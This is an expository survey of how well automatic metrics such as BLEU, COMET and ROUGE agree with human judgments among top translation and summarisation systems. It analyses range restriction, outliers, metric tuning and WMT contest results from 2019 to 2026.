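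They also checked whether the correlation declined where the systems were good. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human translators. Among the top systems, the correlation fell in two of these pairs (German–English and English–German), stayed about the same in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far behind human translators. This pattern fits better with the theory that the correlation depends on how close together the systems are in quality than with the theory that metrics fail because the systems are good.

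The sliding windows are weaker evidence than they may seem, however. Correlations over four systems are just as noisy at the bottom of the ranking as at the top, so a moderate decline in reliability would not be visible. The windows also have the same number of systems but not the same spread in quality, and a window that includes a very bad system gets a high correlation for that reason alone. Mathur and colleagues said that, with 10 to 15 systems per language pair, this method could not determine whether metrics work as well at the top of the ranking as lower down.

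### Outliers

Mathur and colleagues regarded the bottom of the ranking as a more serious problem. Almost any metric can separate a very poor system from the rest, and Pearson's r gives that system great weight. When they repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English–German systems at random, every metric they plotted correlated above 0.97 with human scores whenever the draw included the worst system. When it included neither of the two worst systems, the correlations varied much more from draw to draw, and YiSi-1 and ESIM usually did much better than BLEU.

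To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured the distance of each system's human score from the median and divided it by a robust estimate of spread, the median of all such distances multiplied by 1.483. They dropped any system for which the result was above 2.5, whether it scored above or below the median. They avoided the usual rule, which drops anything too many standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme outlier inflates the standard deviation and can hide others. They used only human scores because an odd metric score may be evidence of a fault in the metric.

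In English–German, the median human score is 0.0875 and the robust spread is 0.18. The worst system is 10.2 times that spread below the median and the second-worst is 2.7 times below, so both are removed as outliers. Under the ordinary rule, the second-worst would have stayed in, because it is less than one standard deviation from the mean.

Removing those two systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and that of another metric, YiSi-2, from 0.92 to −0.01. This again selects systems by their human scores, so the formula can predict the correlations to expect. The remaining 20 systems keep 34% of the original spread.

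| Metric | All 22 systems | Predicted for the other 20 | Observed for the other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

For five of the six metrics, the drop is almost exactly what the narrower spread predicts. BLEU ranked the 20 ordinary systems as well as its correlation of 0.97 implied, given how similar they were. Applying the formula again, starting from 0.81 over 20 systems, gives 0.63 for the top ten, almost the same as the 0.61 predicted from the full set. The outlier had raised the correlation by widening the range of scores, without distorting the line that relates BLEU to human scores.

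YiSi-2's correlation of −0.01 over 20 systems, by contrast, is evidence of a real fault, because with a true correlation of 0.63, chance would normally give a value between 0.26 and 0.84. The metric separated one terrible system from the others but did not put the rest in a meaningful order. Over all 22 systems, its correlation was only slightly lower than BLEU's, so nobody could have told from those two correlations that BLEU was useful for ranking ordinary systems and YiSi-2 was not.

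The table also shows that small differences between correlations near 1 become large after selection. Over all the systems, BLEU correlates at 0.97 and ESIM at 0.99, but among the 20 ordinary systems they correlate at 0.81 and 0.93. Selection acts on the ratio of explained to unexplained spread, which was almost twice as large for ESIM even before selection. The results also depend on the software used. These BLEU figures come from a standardised implementation, while an older program with different settings correlated at 0.92 over all the systems and at only 0.42 without the outliers.

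Outliers sometimes lower a metric's correlation with human scores. In Gujarati–English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues removed a bad system that most metrics had scored too high. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave the worst system a very high score, and removing that system changed the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Reporting only the correlations without outliers would have hidden both mistakes, which matter to anyone who wants a metric to catch broken systems.

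### Were the references to blame?

Some of the scatter in BLEU comes from the reference. A fluent system may express the right meaning in words that the professional translator did not choose, and it then gets a lower BLEU score. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) tested this by scoring the same 22 English–German systems against three new sets of references. BLEU agreed better with the human ranking with each new set than with the original, and best with a paraphrased version of the original set. Agreement on the order of the top seven systems also improved.

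Better references removed some of the disagreement between BLEU and the human scores for the strongest systems, so it was not entirely due to chance or noise in those scores. This doesn't show that BLEU got worse as systems improved, because a reference that favours some wordings over others adds scatter at every level of quality.

### What a difference in BLEU was worth

Researchers usually compare their own system's score with a rival's, rather than using a correlation directly, and claim an improvement if theirs is higher. Mathur and colleagues therefore took all 1,362 pairs of systems within each language pair and checked whether a difference in the metric corresponded to a difference that human raters could detect.

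The raters preferred one of the two systems in about half of the pairs for which BLEU showed no statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points. With a gap of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most published papers reported gains of 1 or 2 points, and a gain of that size corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time.

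These proportions need careful interpretation, because two systems without a significant difference in human ratings may still differ by an amount too small for the raters to detect. The pairs also overlap, since each system appears in many of them, and 231 of the 1,362 pairs came from English–German alone. But unlike a top-N correlation, the comparison uses all the systems and tests the decision people actually make.

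TER led to much the same mistakes as BLEU, while chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM led to fewer. More than half of the wrong decisions based on any one of the five metrics would also have been made with the other four, so relying on agreement between several metrics would have helped less than one might hope. Mathur and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using BLEU and TER to compare systems, and that they support any important claim with human evaluation.

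### Single sentences show the opposite pattern

In *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, Fomicheva and Specia (2019) found that when metrics score single sentences, they agree with human ratings better on good translations than on bad ones. If metrics really did fail on good translations, the failure should have appeared here too. Many researchers had expected it to, because a good translation can differ from the reference in acceptable ways. Fomicheva and Specia took 3,360 sentences that systems had translated into English for the 2016 contest, each with the average rating of up to 15 people, and split them at the median human score. BLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.46 in the better half and 0.16 in the worse half, and all 20 metrics tested did better on the better half.

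Translations identical to the reference raised BLEU's correlation in the better half, because they automatically get a perfect score and are nearly always good. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.36, still more than twice the figure for the worse half.

To allow for restricted range, Fomicheva and Specia also used a second method, which estimates the strength of the relation around each point without cutting the data into groups, and they found the same pattern. The formula for restricted range leads to a similar conclusion. If human scores follow a bell curve, BLEU's overall correlation of 0.49 should fall to about 0.26 in the best and worst quarters of the sentences, and to about 0.11 in the two middle quarters, where scores are packed closest together. The observed correlations, from the worst quarter to the best, were 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.45, and the last falls to 0.28 without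 the exact matches. With those matches excluded, three of the four quarters are about where they would be if BLEU were equally accurate at every quality level, while the worst quarter is far below.

Once a translation shares almost no runs of words with the reference, its BLEU score cannot go much lower, however bad the translation is. Fomicheva and Specia give an example of two sentences translated from Turkish. In the first, the system translated the main words but lost the grammar that connected them. In the second, it left several words in Turkish, which made the sentence incomprehensible. The raters gave them −0.35 and −0.78, but their BLEU scores were 0.07 and 0.05. Metrics that match characters or synonyms did better on bad translations because they could detect more similarities to the reference.

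This result clearly shows a real change in a proxy's behaviour at the bottom of the scale. A similar change could still have occurred at the top, among the best systems of 2019. The translations came from 2016, and their best quarter may not have been as good as the output of the leading systems three years later. The correlation also compares translations of different sentences, whereas a contest compares systems on the same text. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that metrics are generally less accurate on good translations.

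### A larger set of pairs

The main obstacle was the shortage of systems, and Microsoft had data on far more of them. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used 2.3 million human ratings that the company had collected for 4,380 systems between 2018 and 2021. It measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as the human raters. One bad outlier cannot dominate this measure, because it affects only the pairs that include it.

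Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Over 3,344 pairs, BLEU had an accuracy of 74.6%, and chrF had 75.6%. The most accurate metric was COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, with 83.4%.

Many of these pairs were so close that the human verdict was doubtful. Among the 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference, BLEU agreed with the raters 88.2% of the time and COMET 96.5%. This implies agreement of about 60% for BLEU and 70% for COMET on the other 1,627 pairs. Both metrics were less accurate when the systems were closer, as expected from range restriction and noise in the ratings. Kocmi and colleagues also looked at 541 pairs where the raters saw a real but not overwhelming difference. BLEU's accuracy on these was 74.3% and COMET's was 90.6%, a gap twice as wide as among all 1,717 pairs with a significant difference.

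In 203 of the 1,717 pairs, the system that the raters had found significantly worse had the higher BLEU score. The median BLEU difference in those pairs was 1.3 points, well within the range that researchers commonly published as progress. Counting only the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference raised BLEU's accuracy from 74.6% to 83.4%. But in 27% of the pairs this excluded, the raters had found one system significantly better.

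Kocmi and colleagues then found signs that the proxy, BLEU, had influenced which comparisons were in the test set. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human raters. Pairs of an old and a new Microsoft model had therefore already been selected using BLEU, while comparisons with other companies' systems had not.

| Pairs with a significant human difference | BLEU | COMET |
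|---|---|---|
| 161 pairs of old and new Microsoft models | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| 246 pairs of a Microsoft model and an outside system | 90.7% | 98.4% |

BLEU looked almost perfect on the company's own models, probably because the raters were never asked about models with low BLEU scores. Any model that people would have preferred despite a lower BLEU score had been dropped before it could count as an error. This selection on the proxy makes the proxy look better instead of worse, because it removes the disagreements. The evidence is indirect, as Kocmi and colleagues say. Nearly every metric did well on the company's own models, so those pairs may have been easy, and only human ratings of the rejected models could settle the matter.

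### What the dispute settled

Neither the negative correlations of Ma and colleagues nor the sliding windows of Mathur and colleagues could show whether BLEU behaved differently among the best systems, because there were too few systems. If BLEU had responded only half as strongly to quality among the ten best English–German systems as it did elsewhere, its expected correlation there would have been 0.36 instead of 0.61. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would have required more than 70 systems in the top group alone, and the whole contest had 22. Later WMT campaigns returned to the problem with newer metrics and with large language models among the entrants.

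The dispute did settle how to read the 0.97 correlation. The figure was correct, but it mostly reflected the gap between one very bad system and 21 reasonable ones, so it gave a researcher comparing two good systems little reason to trust a lead of a point or two. The dispute also settled which metric to choose, and this required no theory about the top of the scale. BLEU was less accurate than COMET on both close and clearly different pairs of systems, but correlations calculated over all the systems had made metrics of very different usefulness look nearly the same.

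## Translation by large language models, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 most teams at WMT were using large language models, and the organisers were ranking systems with COMET and similar networks trained on human ratings. On Microsoft's pairs of systems, COMET's scores had matched human judgements much better than BLEU's. That also gives developers a reason to optimise for it, either by training a translation system to score well on such a metric or by using the metric to pick the system's outputs. This metric tuning can make a proxy fail among the best systems even when there are many of them and their quality varies widely.

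### Two automatic winners

In the 2024 WMT general translation task, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human raters preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), Claude won nine pairs in the human ratings and Tower70B won eight (systems that the ratings cannot separate share a win). The metrics therefore ranked a very good system first but overstated its lead.

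The likely reason is that Tower70B chose its translations using COMET, the same metric the organisers used to rank the systems. It used Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which generates many translations of a text, compares each with the others using a metric, and keeps the one with the best average score. The winner's curse therefore inflates the COMET scores of its translations.

The mismatch between automatic and human rankings was larger in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs they judged. In most pairs, the raters used Error Span Annotation, marking each error as minor or major and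 then scoring the passage from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
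| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

(The places count the professional human translation as an entrant, and a range means that the ratings could not separate the systems within it.)

Shy-hunyuan-MT was first in the automatic ranking in all seven of these pairs, but the raters placed it anywhere from tied for first to near the bottom. It was still the best of the small open systems in ten pairs. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using two automatic scores as the reward: XCOMET-XXL, a large relative of COMET, and GEMBA, a set of prompts for grading translations with a language model. The organisers' automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET, and GEMBA with different language models.

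### How the automatic ranking chose what people judged

The organisers had 60 systems and could not afford to have people rate them all, so they used an automatic ranking called AutoRank to decide which ones the raters would see. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe how it works:

1. Five metrics score every paragraph. Two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, working from GEMBA prompts. The other three, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, are networks trained on human ratings.
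2. Each metric's paragraph scores are averaged to give one score per system.
3. To put the metrics on a common scale, the organisers subtract the median system's score and divide by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile. A few terrible systems therefore cannot squeeze all the others together.
4. They average the five results with equal weight.
5. They stretch the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

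For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the main metrics work, AutoRank used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches words.

The organisers then took the eight best constrained systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) and added the best remaining systems until they had about 18. A system that was not selected kept its AutoRank position as its official result.

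Human ratings exist only for systems that the proxy, AutoRank, had already selected. In English–Egyptian Arabic, people judged 18 of 37 systems, and the standard deviation of AutoRank scores among those 18 was 0.36 times that of the whole field (u = 0.36). If AutoRank correlated with quality at 0.9 across all 37 systems, the correlation would fall to about 0.60 among those 18.

As at Microsoft, a badly underrated system never reaches the raters, so the cut hides that mistake. IRB-MT ranked 22nd of the 37 systems on AutoRank for Egyptian Arabic and reached human evaluation only through the places reserved for constrained systems. The raters put it sixth among the machines, well above Shy-hunyuan-MT. Several larger models scored slightly better than IRB-MT on AutoRank but had no reserved places, so nobody knows how the raters would have scored them.

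The same selection may have distorted comparisons between metrics. Selection on the wartime pilot stanine lowered the validity of the stanine's component tests about twice as much as that of other tests. Selection on AutoRank should likewise have narrowed the range of scores from its five component metrics, and from close relatives such as COMET, more than the range of scores from BLEU or YiSi-1. This could partly explain why the older metrics did surprisingly well in 2025. It cannot fully explain it, because GPT-4.1 was also a component of AutoRank and was among the best metrics that year.

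### The metrics disagreed about the same systems

The published scores make it possible to compare individual metrics with the raters on exactly the same systems. These are the correlations for two language pairs:

| Metric | English–Czech, 19 systems | English–Egyptian Arabic, 18 systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with GEMBA prompts | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.43 | −0.59 |
| AutoRank (all five metrics) | 0.80 | −0.29 |

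Good systems could still be ranked for Czech. GPT-4.1 ordered them nearly as the raters did, although it put its own translations second and the raters put them sixth. XCOMET did much worse. It gave its highest score to Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the raters put second, and its second-highest to Laniqo, which the raters put 17th of 19 and GPT-4.1 put last. Laniqo's developers had used Minimum Bayes Risk decoding and automatic quality scores to choose its outputs, which helps explain why XCOMET scored it so highly.

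Seven of the 19 systems are general-purpose language models that nobody had adapted for the contest, including Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude. XCOMET's correlation with human scores is 0.80 among these seven, compared with 0.43 among all 19. If narrow spread were the main problem, the correlation should be lower among the seven, because their human scores have only 60% of the spread of the full 19. The formula for range restriction predicts 0.28. With only seven systems, however, the 95% interval for the 0.80 correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.97, so this result alone could be luck.

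Egyptian Arabic is a clearer failure. Even with only 18 systems, the 95% interval for XCOMET's correlation of −0.59 stays below zero, and range restriction on the metric or on quality alone never changes the sign of a correlation. Many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety the task required, and raters scored those translations close to zero. A metric that has no information about the requested variety cannot penalise the wrong one, whereas the GEMBA prompt names the target language. The failure is partly due to this missing information and would have occurred without any tuning, but tuning may have made it worse if the metrics rewarded systems for writing standard Arabic.

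### Leaving out the tuned systems

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested for metric tuning more broadly. They evaluated each metric on all the systems that people had judged, then on only those very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They averaged the results over 14 language pairs.

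The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, a version of pairwise accuracy that also compares the metric's statistical confidence in each ranking with the raters'. A metric therefore loses little for misordering two systems that the raters could barely separate. The metric sentinel-src, which receives the source text but not the translation, scored 0.509, roughly the score expected from a metric with no information about the systems.

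| Metric | All judged systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| CommandR7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

Removing the suspect systems improved the metrics that developers were most likely to have tuned on, but barely changed BLEU, YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1. Narrow spread cannot easily explain this pattern, because a spread that made the smaller group harder or easier to rank should have affected all the good metrics. The gain was mostly confined to COMET and its relatives, which points to something specific to them. COMET22 was 0.082 behind YiSi-1 before the removal and 0.019 behind afterwards, so the suspect systems account for about three-quarters of the gap.

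Sentinel-cand has the largest gain in the table. It is a network that receives only the translation, without the source text or a reference. Lavie and colleagues include it as a control, because a metric with so little information should do badly. Developers had little reason to tune on it directly. But it was trained on the same kind of human ratings as COMET, so it probably gives high scores to some of the same features of a translation. Systems tuned on COMET may have learned to produce text with those features whether or not it matches the source.

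This comparison still does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the set of systems changed in other ways too. The remaining systems were mostly large general-purpose models, while those no longer included were often small models specialised for translation. COMET might misjudge specialised models for reasons unrelated to tuning. CommandR7B, a small language model used as a judge, lost 0.090, more than COMET22 gained, and tuning does not obviously explain that loss. A change of this size in a single metric could therefore come from the mix of systems. The consistent gains across the COMET family are better evidence than any single figure.

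A stronger test would compare tuned and untuned versions of the same system, and WMT25 included something close to this. Cohere's model Command A took part unmodified, as did CommandA-WMT, a version that its developers had trained on better and worse translations and combined with Minimum Bayes Risk decoding. People judged both versions in seven language pairs, not counting Maasai, for which no system produced usable translations.

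AutoRank placed the adapted version higher in all seven, but the raters scored it higher in five. In English–Czech, its AutoRank improved from 8.8 to 3.6 and its human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6, so a large part of that gain was real. In Czech–German, its AutoRank improved from 4.8 to 2.1, but its human score fell slightly, from 86.8 to 85.6. In Egyptian Arabic, its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1, while its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

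This suggests that tuning usually improves the translation but tends to improve the score more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of metric tuning, because the developers changed several things at once. Still, it shows why a team cannot check its work with a metric it used to produce that work, even if the metric was accurate beforehand. Lavie and colleagues warn developers of the same problem with any metric used in training.

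Tuning raises some translation systems' scores more than their quality justifies. This breaks the assumptions behind the correction for range restriction, so the correction does not help. Optimising a chatbot's answers against a reward model causes the same problem.

### Harder texts

When many systems translate easy text almost perfectly, their average scores are nearly the same. The best English–Spanish systems at WMT24, for example, were close to flawless. The WMT25 organisers changed the texts in two stages to try to separate the systems.

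In the first stage, difficulty sampling, a network estimated from the source text alone how well systems would translate each paragraph. The organisers removed garbled documents by hand and kept those with the lowest average estimates. They did this for news, social media and speech, where they had enough material to choose from. The second stage, diversity sampling, came after the systems had translated everything. The organisers measured how much the translations of each passage differed and sent raters only the half of the passages with the most varied translations. Rating nearly identical translations costs money and provides little evidence about which system is best.

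Both methods are meant to reverse range restriction by widening the differences between systems. The correction formula implies that a correlation of 0.65 would rise to 0.86 if harder texts doubled the spread of quality among the finalists and the metric's scatter stayed the same. But the scatter may well grow too, because difficult passages can contain slang, speech-recognition errors or a long context, which also make translations harder for a metric to score accurately. A metric validated on these texts may also look better than it would on everyday ones.

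Some evidence suggests that the texts did become harder. Literary passages, which the organisers had not filtered for difficulty, received the highest scores, and filtered speech received the lowest. But Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the literary scores may be high because raters who count errors can miss a loss of style.

A wider spread in translation quality also makes human raters agree more. On passages that every rater in a language pair scored, the average correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where some translations were good and many were close to worthless. It was 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, where most systems were good. Differences between the raters may explain some of this gap, because the Arabic ratings came from three people and the Japanese and Chinese ones from about 40 each. A low correlation between raters on good translations does not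 by itself mean that the raters were careless.

The remaining disagreement between annotators limits how well anyone can test a metric on the best systems. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that people agree less about minor errors than about major ones. They point out that as systems improve, minor errors increasingly decide which of two close systems is better. Human ratings are therefore least reliable for the comparisons that require the most precision.

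More careful rating methods may help distinguish the best systems. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's own ratings of a sample left seven of eight systems statistically tied. New ratings separated the same systems into six groups under one method and seven under another. But different methods also produced different rankings, so a method that separates systems more finely does not necessarily rank them more accurately.

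### Galen's Greek

The effect of spread is easiest to see in a study of two ancient medical texts. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to translate ten passages from each of two works by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. *On Mixtures*, which explains a theory of bodily qualities, already had two English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a collection of recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, settled their disagreements, and converted the result into a score out of 100.

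The 30 translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Those of the drug recipes averaged 79.9, with a standard deviation of 26.2. The correlations of the automatic metrics with the specialists' scores were very different in the two works:

| Metric | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| chrF++ | 0.00 | 0.55 |
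| BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 |

None of the seven metrics in the study correlated significantly with the specialists' judgments of the *On Mixtures* translations. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics cannot distinguish between good translations.

The data do not quite establish this. The translations of *On Mixtures* have only 18% as much spread as those of the recipes. If BERTScore worked equally well on both, the formula would predict a correlation of 0.28 on *On Mixtures*, and for COMET it would predict 0.14. Detecting a correlation of 0.28 reliably would take nearly 100 translations, and the study had 30, from only ten passages. COMET's −0.07 is well within the range that chance would produce around 0.14. BERTScore's −0.10 is at the very edge of the range for 0.28, so there may be some real loss of accuracy, but it is hard to be confident. (The calculation also treats the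 two works as one pool, although they differ in vocabulary and in the number of reference translations.)

The high figures for the recipes need similar caution. All three models badly mistranslated two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants, and those six translations produced most of the spread. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 26.2 to 7.5. When the researchers used only the order of the translations, which limits the influence of extreme scores, BERTScore and COMET still correlated at 0.71 and 0.65. The other metrics no longer correlated significantly, so their apparent success depended on those two passages.

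Even COMET greatly understated how bad these translations were. The specialists scored the two passages 56.7 points lower than the other recipes on average, but COMET's average dropped only from 77.3 to 72.5. It gave 73.3 to a translation that the specialists scored zero. Despite the correlation of 0.62, a reader could not tell from a COMET score whether the recipe was safe to rely on.

### The 2026 contest

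For WMT26, held in Budapest in late October 2026, the organisers announced that they would no longer use automatic metrics to choose which systems people judged (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Under the published plan (WMT, 2026), raters would see every system at first and then see the weaker ones less and less often. They would also compare several translations of the same text side by side, using the method in *Contrastive ESA* (2026).

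This design addresses two of the earlier problems. Human raters can now correct the ranking of a system that the metrics underrate, and the strongest systems get the most ratings, which reduces noise where the systems are closest. Metric developers also get human scores for every system, so they can calculate how much the correlation should fall among the top systems. The weaker systems' scores will be less precise, but still precise enough to show that a system is far behind.

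The references also changed, which could introduce a new bias. Earlier references had mostly been professional translations written from scratch. WMT said the new ones would come from people correcting machine translations, or from a process that generates several candidates and selects among them. A corrected translation probably keeps some of the original system's wording, so metrics that match words could favour that system over an equally good rival, even without tuning.

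Human ratings also remain hard to get. In July 2026 the organisers of the metrics task dropped English–Korean because they could not get ratings for it, and English–Japanese because they might not be able to.

Metric developers had to submit their scores before the human ratings were available. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one entry, which used a language model to judge the translations. FACET ranked Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models such as GLM 4-9B near the bottom. Removing one of its three checks changed about a tenth of the individual scores but left the order of the systems unchanged. This ranking is plausible, but Shy-hunyuan-MT's first places in 2025 also seemed plausible until people read the translations. Wayfinder is easy to separate from a small open model, whereas human ratings are needed to determine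 whether FACET put the top three in the right order.

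## Summarisation metrics among the best systems

For nearly twenty years, researchers scored automatic summaries mainly with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording in a human-written reference summary also appears in the system's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

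Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe two ways to validate a summarisation metric. System-level validation correlates the systems' average metric scores with their average human scores, as at WMT, and suits someone comparing systems. Summary-level validation correlates metric and human scores across different systems' summaries of one article, then averages the correlations over articles. It suits someone picking the best of several candidate summaries.

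Both usually rely on systems of very different quality, which raises the correlation. Some evaluators widen the range on purpose. Dai and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark that includes summaries from models trained for only 250 steps.

### The top systems of 2020

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) tested metrics on 25 of the best systems of the time. Eleven were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write their own). Each system summarised the same 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection that uses the highlights published with each story as the reference summary.

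To get human scores, Bhandari and colleagues split each reference summary into about ten short facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6–1". Four crowd workers then marked which facts they could infer from each system's summary. The researchers also used older human scores from the Text Analysis Conference's TAC-2008 and TAC-2009 contests. They ranked the systems by human score and recomputed each metric's system-level correlation for only the top k systems.

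| Collection | Correlation as k became smaller |
|---|---|
| TAC-2008 | Fell, and became negative for the top few |
| TAC-2009 | Negative for ROUGE-2 whenever k was below 50 |
| CNN/DailyMail, extractive | Rose for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L |
| CNN/DailyMail, abstractive | Stayed high for ROUGE-2 at every k |
| CNN/DailyMail, both types together | Fell, and became negative for the top few |

The exceptions show that metrics do not always fail among the best systems, but they do not show that ROUGE-2 is reliable there. Bhandari and colleagues had too few systems to test whether any of these changes was statistically significant. As with the English–Chinese translation systems of 2019, the rise may be due to chance or to errors on the weaker systems.

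Chance is unlikely to explain ROUGE-2's poor performance over dozens of systems in TAC-2009. If the true correlation among 40 systems were 0.5, a negative correlation would occur less than one time in a thousand. But ROUGE also did badly across all the TAC-2009 systems, so the failure looks general to that data rather than confined to the top systems.

The most informative comparison is among the last three rows of the table, which cover the same articles. ROUGE-2 ranked systems well within each type, but not when Bhandari and colleagues combined the two types. This could happen if ROUGE gives one type higher scores than the other at equal quality. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.96 with quality within each type, but scores one type higher by a whole standard deviation of quality. If the types are equally good and equally common, the correlation over both is still 0.86. Among systems with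 only 30% of the original spread in quality, the correlation falls to 0.71 within each type and to 0.46 over both. The bias is the same size as before, but it affects the ranking more when systems differ less in quality. If the type with the higher scores is also slightly worse among the top few systems, the correlation can become negative. Bhandari and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the pattern even if ROUGE-2 were no less accurate within each type among the top systems.

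A steady bias of this kind might also explain an odd result for MoverScore, which compares texts using numerical representations of their words. On the extractive systems, its correlation with human scores was 0.74 at summary level but only 0.05 at system level. A small bias for or against a particular system hardly matters when comparing single summaries, which vary a lot in quality. Averaging over 100 articles removes most of that variation but not the bias. With 11 systems, the 0.05 is uncertain (95% interval −0.57 to 0.63), though even the upper end is below 0.74.

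### Pairs with close scores

A researcher who has built a new summariser usually wants to know whether it is better than one rival with a slightly lower score. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 to measure such differences in score. On average, the best system in each paper beat the second-best by 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale.

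They then measured how well metrics rank systems that are this close:

1. Compute each system's average metric score over the full CNN/DailyMail test set of 11,490 articles, and its average human score over the 100 articles that people judged.
2. List every possible pair of systems.
3. Keep only the pairs whose metric scores differ by less than a chosen gap, such as 0.5 ROUGE points.
4. Compute Kendall's tau between the metric and the human scores over these pairs alone.
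5. Repeat with wider gaps until every pair is included.

Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1's ranking of system pairs with human judgements on Bhandari and colleagues' data and on SummEval, a similar benchmark with 16 systems. Over all pairs, Kendall's tau was 0.73 and 0.45, respectively. Over pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, it was 0.0 and 0.08. When one system led another by a margin this small, which is typical of published papers, human judges were about as likely to prefer either.

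BERTScore, which matches words by their BERT representations, did better. On the 20% of SummEval pairs with the closest BERTScores, its tau was 0.42, compared with 0.77 over all pairs.

These drops look dramatic, but an unchanged metric should also do much worse on close pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a metric and the human scores put a pair in the same order is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\; z\right)$$

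Here z is the gap between the two metric scores, divided by the standard deviation of such gaps over all pairs, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The fraction is the ratio of explained to unexplained spread from the formula for range restriction. When z is zero, P is 50% for any imperfect metric, because equal scores give no evidence about which system is better.

Pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart made up about a fifth of all pairs in SummEval. For the closest fifth, z is at most 0.25. A metric with an overall tau of 0.45 should then have a tau of about 0.09 on those pairs, and ROUGE had 0.08. BERTScore had 0.42, which was better than the predicted 0.26. ROUGE's near-zero result therefore follows from its mediocre overall correlation and the very small gap, and is no sign of a special weakness with close systems.

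Unlike taking the top k, this test selects systems for close scores, whatever their quality, so two poor systems with nearly equal scores count as much as two excellent ones. The top ten systems may also include one that is far ahead of the others and easy to rank. In the data of Bhandari and colleagues, the ROUGE scores form a low, a middle and a high cluster about 5 points apart, so many of the close pairs come from below the top. The test cannot show whether ROUGE works less well on good systems, and Deutsch and colleagues do not use it for that. They consider it a more principled way to choose comparisons than removing outliers, which Mathur and colleagues had done for translation, because it matches the decision researchers face.

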